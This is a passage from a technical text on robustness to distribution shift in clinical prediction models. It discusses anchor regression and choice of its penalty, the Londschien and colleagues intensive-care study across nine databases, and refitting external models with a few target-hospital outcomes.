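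Range checks on single inputs also miss unusual combinations. If two standardised inputs have correlation 0.95 in training, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre in each input, but hardly any training patient resembles the second. A distance that scales each direction by its training standard deviation gives 2.0 for the first point and 12.6 for the second. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* uses a distance of this kind and reports the share of test observations beyond the 95th percentile of the training distances, which should be about 5% without a shift. A second measure also takes into account how far beyond that boundary the observations lie.

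*Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) describes a related method that takes its threshold from cross-validation. If the held-out data were never further than some distance from their training data, the cross-validated error is weak evidence of how the model performs on observations beyond that distance. With whole hospitals held out, this threshold shows which patients in a new hospital the test results can apply to.

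None of these checks uses the outcome. In one test in *TabularMath*, 96% of the test outcomes exceeded every training outcome, although on average 82% of the test cases had all their main inputs in range. Input checks also can't detect a change in what we can infer about a hidden confounder from the inputs. Detecting that change requires outcomes from the new hospital.

### Whether the linear shift set contains the new hospital

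Another check asks how large γ would have to be for the linear theorem to cover the new hospital. Let mₑ be the mean vector of the inputs and the outcome in training hospital e, measured from the overall training mean, and let m be the same vector for the new hospital. For fixed shifts, the linear shift set requires

m mᵀ ≼ γ Σₑ wₑ mₑmₑᵀ

Solving the structural equations turns the original condition on the shift into this condition on observed variables. Each variable alone gives a lower bound on γ, equal to the new hospital's squared difference from the training mean divided by the average of that squared difference across the training hospitals. The bounds from the inputs can be computed before outcomes are available.

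The condition also limits the direction of m. The means of six training hospitals differ in at most five directions, so with 100 inputs a new hospital will almost never meet the condition exactly, whatever γ is. The check still helps distinguish a hospital whose shift roughly resembles the training shifts from one whose shift is far outside them.

### The intensive-care study

Londschien and colleagues carried out the largest test of anchor methods so far, with about 400,000 patients and 10 million observations. Before the analysis, they reserved three of the nine databases as "truly out-of-distribution" because their patients or available measurements differed most. The table includes two outcome summaries to show how much the databases differ. Creatinine is a blood marker of kidney function.

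| Database | Source and years | Patients | Circulatory failure within 8 hours | Mean log creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 207 US hospitals, 2015–2016 | 188,257 | 17.8% | 0.23 |
| MIMIC-IV | Boston, 2008–2022 | 65,204 | 13.2% | 0.27 |
| HiRID | Switzerland, 2008–2016 | 33,586 | 5.2% | 0.12 |
| MIMIC-III (older part) | Boston, 2001–2008 | 27,337 | 13.4% | 0.23 |
| SICdb | Salzburg, 2013–2021 | 21,403 | 3.9% | 0.12 |
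| AUMCdb | Amsterdam, 2003–2016 | 19,993 | 9.3% | 0.22 |
| NWICU (reserved) | 12 hospitals around Chicago, 2020–2022 | 22,969 | 15.1% | 0.25 |
| PICdb (reserved) | Children's hospital in China, 2010–2018 | 12,565 | 1.2% | −0.38 |
| Zigong (reserved) | Patients with suspected infection in China, 2019–2020 | 2,583 | 4.6% | 0.05 |

The four tasks were to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, log lactate in 4 hours and log creatinine in 24 hours, using 100 to 200 inputs. To test on each of the six core databases, Londschien and colleagues trained on the other five. To test on the reserved databases, they trained on all six. They split the data by patient, so one patient's hourly records never appeared on both sides of a split. The anchor was the database label.

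The two Boston databases come from the same hospital, which changed its recording system in 2008. Training on one and testing on the other therefore tests a change of period and software more than a change of hospital. The outcome definitions also differ in the reserved databases, because urine output is rarely recorded in them and blood pressure is rarely recorded in two of them. Londschien and colleagues therefore allowed these measurements to be missing when labelling a patient as free of kidney injury or circulatory failure. Part of the measured shift in these two tasks may come from this difference in labelling.

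### Where the penalty helped

For log creatinine, boosted trees with γ above 1 lowered the squared error by about 1% on eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III and NWICU, and by about 3% on the paediatric database PICdb. Londschien and colleagues report no comparable gain on the other four databases. Linear anchor regression lowered the error by about 1% to 3% on SICdb, Zigong and PICdb, and by less on eICU and MIMIC-III. The gain therefore depends on the model as well as on the hospital.

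For kidney injury, the measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AuPRC), which averages precision (the share of alarms that are correct) over all levels of recall (the share of events that trigger an alarm). The penalty improved AuPRC by about 1% on some databases and about 4% on PICdb. For lactate and circulatory failure, it also helped on some databases, often the reserved ones.

AuPRC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so adding the same amount to every score in a hospital would change the mean residual there but not the AuPRC. To improve AuPRC on PICdb, the penalty must have changed how the model uses the inputs, not just corrected the hospital's average prediction. This is consistent with the penalty reducing the model's reliance on unstable relationships.

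These percentages are the gains at the best γ on each target's own test curve. Every curve includes γ = 1, which is ordinary boosting, so the best γ can never look worse than ordinary boosting, and noise alone can produce a small apparent gain. An analyst choosing γ without outcomes from the target would see a smaller gain. Still, the results compare well with earlier work on intensive-care data, where, as Londschien and colleagues note, many methods for new environments barely improved on simple baselines.

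### Gains measured in patients

To judge whether a 1% gain matters, Londschien and colleagues estimated how many patients from the target database a locally trained model would need to match the external one. They drew subsets of 25, 35, 50 and more patients, trained a local model on each, and repeated this 20 times. Their estimate is the number of patients at which the median local model reaches the external model's accuracy, interpolated on a logarithmic scale between subset sizes.

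If the local learning curve is so flat that doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 patients lowers the squared error only from 0.200 to 0.198, a 1% improvement is equivalent to 1,000 additional patients. When the curve is steep, even a large percentage improvement is equivalent to only a few. The curve was steep on PICdb, where fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the creatinine models, and the 3% improvement corresponded to a relatively small increase in that number.

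The penalty roughly doubled the equivalent number of patients for boosted trees on MIMIC-III and for linear models on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. These results only loosely support Londschien and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty helps most in the databases furthest from the training data, because PICdb is by far the most distant on this scale, and eICU and MIMIC-III were not among the reserved databases.

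The scale also mixes distance with how quickly a local model learns. For circulatory failure, a patient contributes about 57 observations in SICdb and 10 in eICU, so the same number of patients can provide very different amounts of data.

### Does the linear guarantee explain the gains?

The means in the table give a rough shift-set check for log creatinine. The average squared difference between the six core databases' means and their overall mean, weighted by number of observations, is about 0.0017. PICdb's squared difference is 0.38, so γ would have to be at least roughly 200 for the linear shift set to contain it. The lower bound is about 20 for Zigong and below 1 for NWICU. PICdb's large value is unsurprising, since children have much lower creatinine than adults and the core databases consist mainly of adults.

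The theorem therefore does not explain the gain on PICdb at moderate γ, even for the linear model. The gain is evidence that the penalty can help with shifts outside its shift set, but it does not show how often this happens. NWICU passes the check for the outcome, but its inputs may still have shifted in directions that the core databases do not cover.

Testing on nine databases also can't verify a worst-case bound. The theorem concerns the largest error over a set of shifts, but each database shows the error under only one. The penalty could improve predictions on most of the nine and still fail severely on a tenth database. It could also not help on some databases without contradicting the theorem.

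Londschien and colleagues originally regarded the unequal noise levels as a departure from the theory. Londschien later proved that they do not conflict with the theory for linear models, but the largest error is still a poor guide for choosing γ.

### Choosing γ

Londschien and colleagues selected γ by holding out one training database at a time, which usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They consider this range reasonable for the core databases but too small for the reserved ones. For binary outcomes, they used log-likelihood instead of AuPRC to select γ because log-likelihood also penalizes badly calibrated probabilities.

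The linear theory predicts small values of γ. Suppose all databases are equally large and their shifts are independent draws from one distribution. With five training databases, the squared distance of a sixth from the training mean is on average 1.5 times that of the training databases. Cross-validation should then favour a γ of about 1.5, apart from estimation error. A γ chosen this way reflects how much the available databases differ from one another, and contains no information about a children's hospital if all of them treat adults.

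Setting γ from the expected size of the shift, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest for linear models, is also difficult. Linear anchor regression with 100 or more inputs needs an ordinary ridge or lasso penalty λ, and in the intensive-care results the best γ was about ten times smaller when λ was ten times larger. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this.

The worked example from the linear theory shows why the two penalties can interact. Adding λb² to its anchor loss gives the coefficient β + d, with

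d = (1 − λβ) / (2 + γ + λ)

The best coefficient for a squared shift of 7 has d = 1/9. Confounding pushes the least-squares coefficient above β. If β = 1, both penalties pull it back, so a larger λ calls for a smaller γ, and reaching the best coefficient requires γ = 7 − 10λ. If β = −1, the ridge penalty pulls the coefficient away from β, and the required γ rises to 7 + 8λ. This explains a trade-off between λ and γ in some systems, but not a constant product of the two. In practice, it is best to tune them together.

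Boosted trees showed no clear interaction of this kind, although their curves were noisier.

### Diagnosis codes as anchors

Londschien and colleagues also tried anchors other than the database label alone. They combined the label with admission type, insurance, hospital ward and year, and separately used diagnosis codes or patient identity. With each of these anchors, some γ above 1 improved linear predictions of lactate on SICdb, NWICU and PICdb. Boosted trees behaved similarly but less regularly.

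The result for diagnosis codes is the most surprising. Hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient and are not exogenous. The part of the residual that the codes explain can include random events that no model could have predicted from the inputs. The linear proof requires this part to come from the anchors' effect on the system. That condition fails here, so γ no longer measures the size of a shift.

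Londschien and colleagues take the result as a sign that anchor regression tolerates some violations of exogeneity. That is a fair description of prediction error in these databases, but the guarantee still requires exogeneity. The penalty may have helped for another reason, such as discouraging errors that are consistent within groups of similar patients.

Using patient identity as the anchor creates very small groups. In the lactate task, eICU has only 2.7 observations per patient. As in other small environments, much of the penalty then falls on noise, and raising γ further has a limited effect.

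### Refitting with a few target patients

Robustness is a substitute for knowledge of the target hospital. Once some of its outcomes are available, an analyst can adapt the external model. For linear models, Londschien and colleagues minimise

Σ (yᵢ − xᵢᵀb)² + α‖b − b_source‖²

over the target patients, where b_source is the anchor-regression fit to the external data. A large α keeps the external coefficients, and a small α lets the local data determine them. For boosted trees, the corresponding method keeps the splits and re-estimates the leaf values. Cross-validation on the target patients chooses γ and the strength of the adaptation together, so the target itself now helps to set γ.

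A model with one input shows when this helps. Suppose the input and the noise have variance 1 and the external coefficient is off by 0.2. The excess squared error is then 0.04 for the external model and about 1/n for a local model with n observations. The last column uses the best possible weighting of the two coefficients:

| Target observations | External model | Local model | Refitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
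| 5 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 400 | 0.040 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

With the best weighting, refitting always performs best, but its advantage is small when there are very few or very many patients. In practice the weighting has to be estimated, and with very few patients a poor estimate can make refitting worse than using the external model unchanged. With very many patients, the local model performs about as well as the refitted one, and for trees it eventually performs better because it can learn its own splits.

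Londschien and colleagues found these three regimes in their data. For the core databases other than SICdb, the external data were as useful as roughly 1,500 to 15,000 local patients and added nothing once 10,000 to 50,000 local patients were available. For lactate and creatinine on PICdb, they were only as useful as about 100 local patients. The upper figures are less certain because the curves extrapolate beyond the patients available in each database, and most databases have fewer than 50,000.

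Other intensive-care studies show the same general pattern. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) adapted a pretrained network to a new dataset to predict mortality. The pretrained network's advantage over training from scratch was greatest with fewer than 5,000 examples. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared data from Dresden and Boston and found that local models generally did better once enough local data were available.

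### How many target outcomes are enough

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many outcomes must be observed in the target environment to choose between linear models trained in other environments on different subsets of the inputs. If the best candidate has little avoidable error in the target and the next best is worse by Δ, about 1/Δ target observations are enough, up to constants and a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. With far fewer observations, no method can reliably avoid an extra error of order Δ.

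In one example, two inputs cause the outcome and two are effects of it. In the target environment, both causes and one of the effects shift by t. A rule that omits the shifted effect has risk 1/2 for every t, while a rule with all four inputs has risk 1/3 + t²/9. At t = 3 the risks differ by 0.83, so a handful of observations can identify the better rule. At t = 1.2 they differ by only 0.007. Detecting that difference would take on the order of 150 observations, but choosing the worse rule would barely increase the risk.

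The procedure of Kostin and colleagues first fits a local model to half the target data and discards every external candidate whose predictions differ from the local model's by more than that model's likely estimation error. If no candidates remain, it returns the local model. Otherwise, it uses the other half of the data to combine the remaining candidates, drops those far from the combination, and repeats. Kostin and colleagues prove that, up to constants, the error of the result never exceeds the usual bound for a local model. In simulations of the example, the procedure did worse than the stable rule at medium shifts with four target observations, but came much closer with eight.

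The theorem assumes bounded data and somewhat more target observations than inputs, so 150 inputs would require several hundred observations. It covers subsets of inputs but not fits with different values of γ, although an analyst could apply the same procedure to those fits.

Refitting adapts a model to one hospital at one time. If that hospital later changes its prescribing policy or recording system, the outcomes used for refitting describe the old conditions, and the analyst again depends on robustness until new outcomes arrive.
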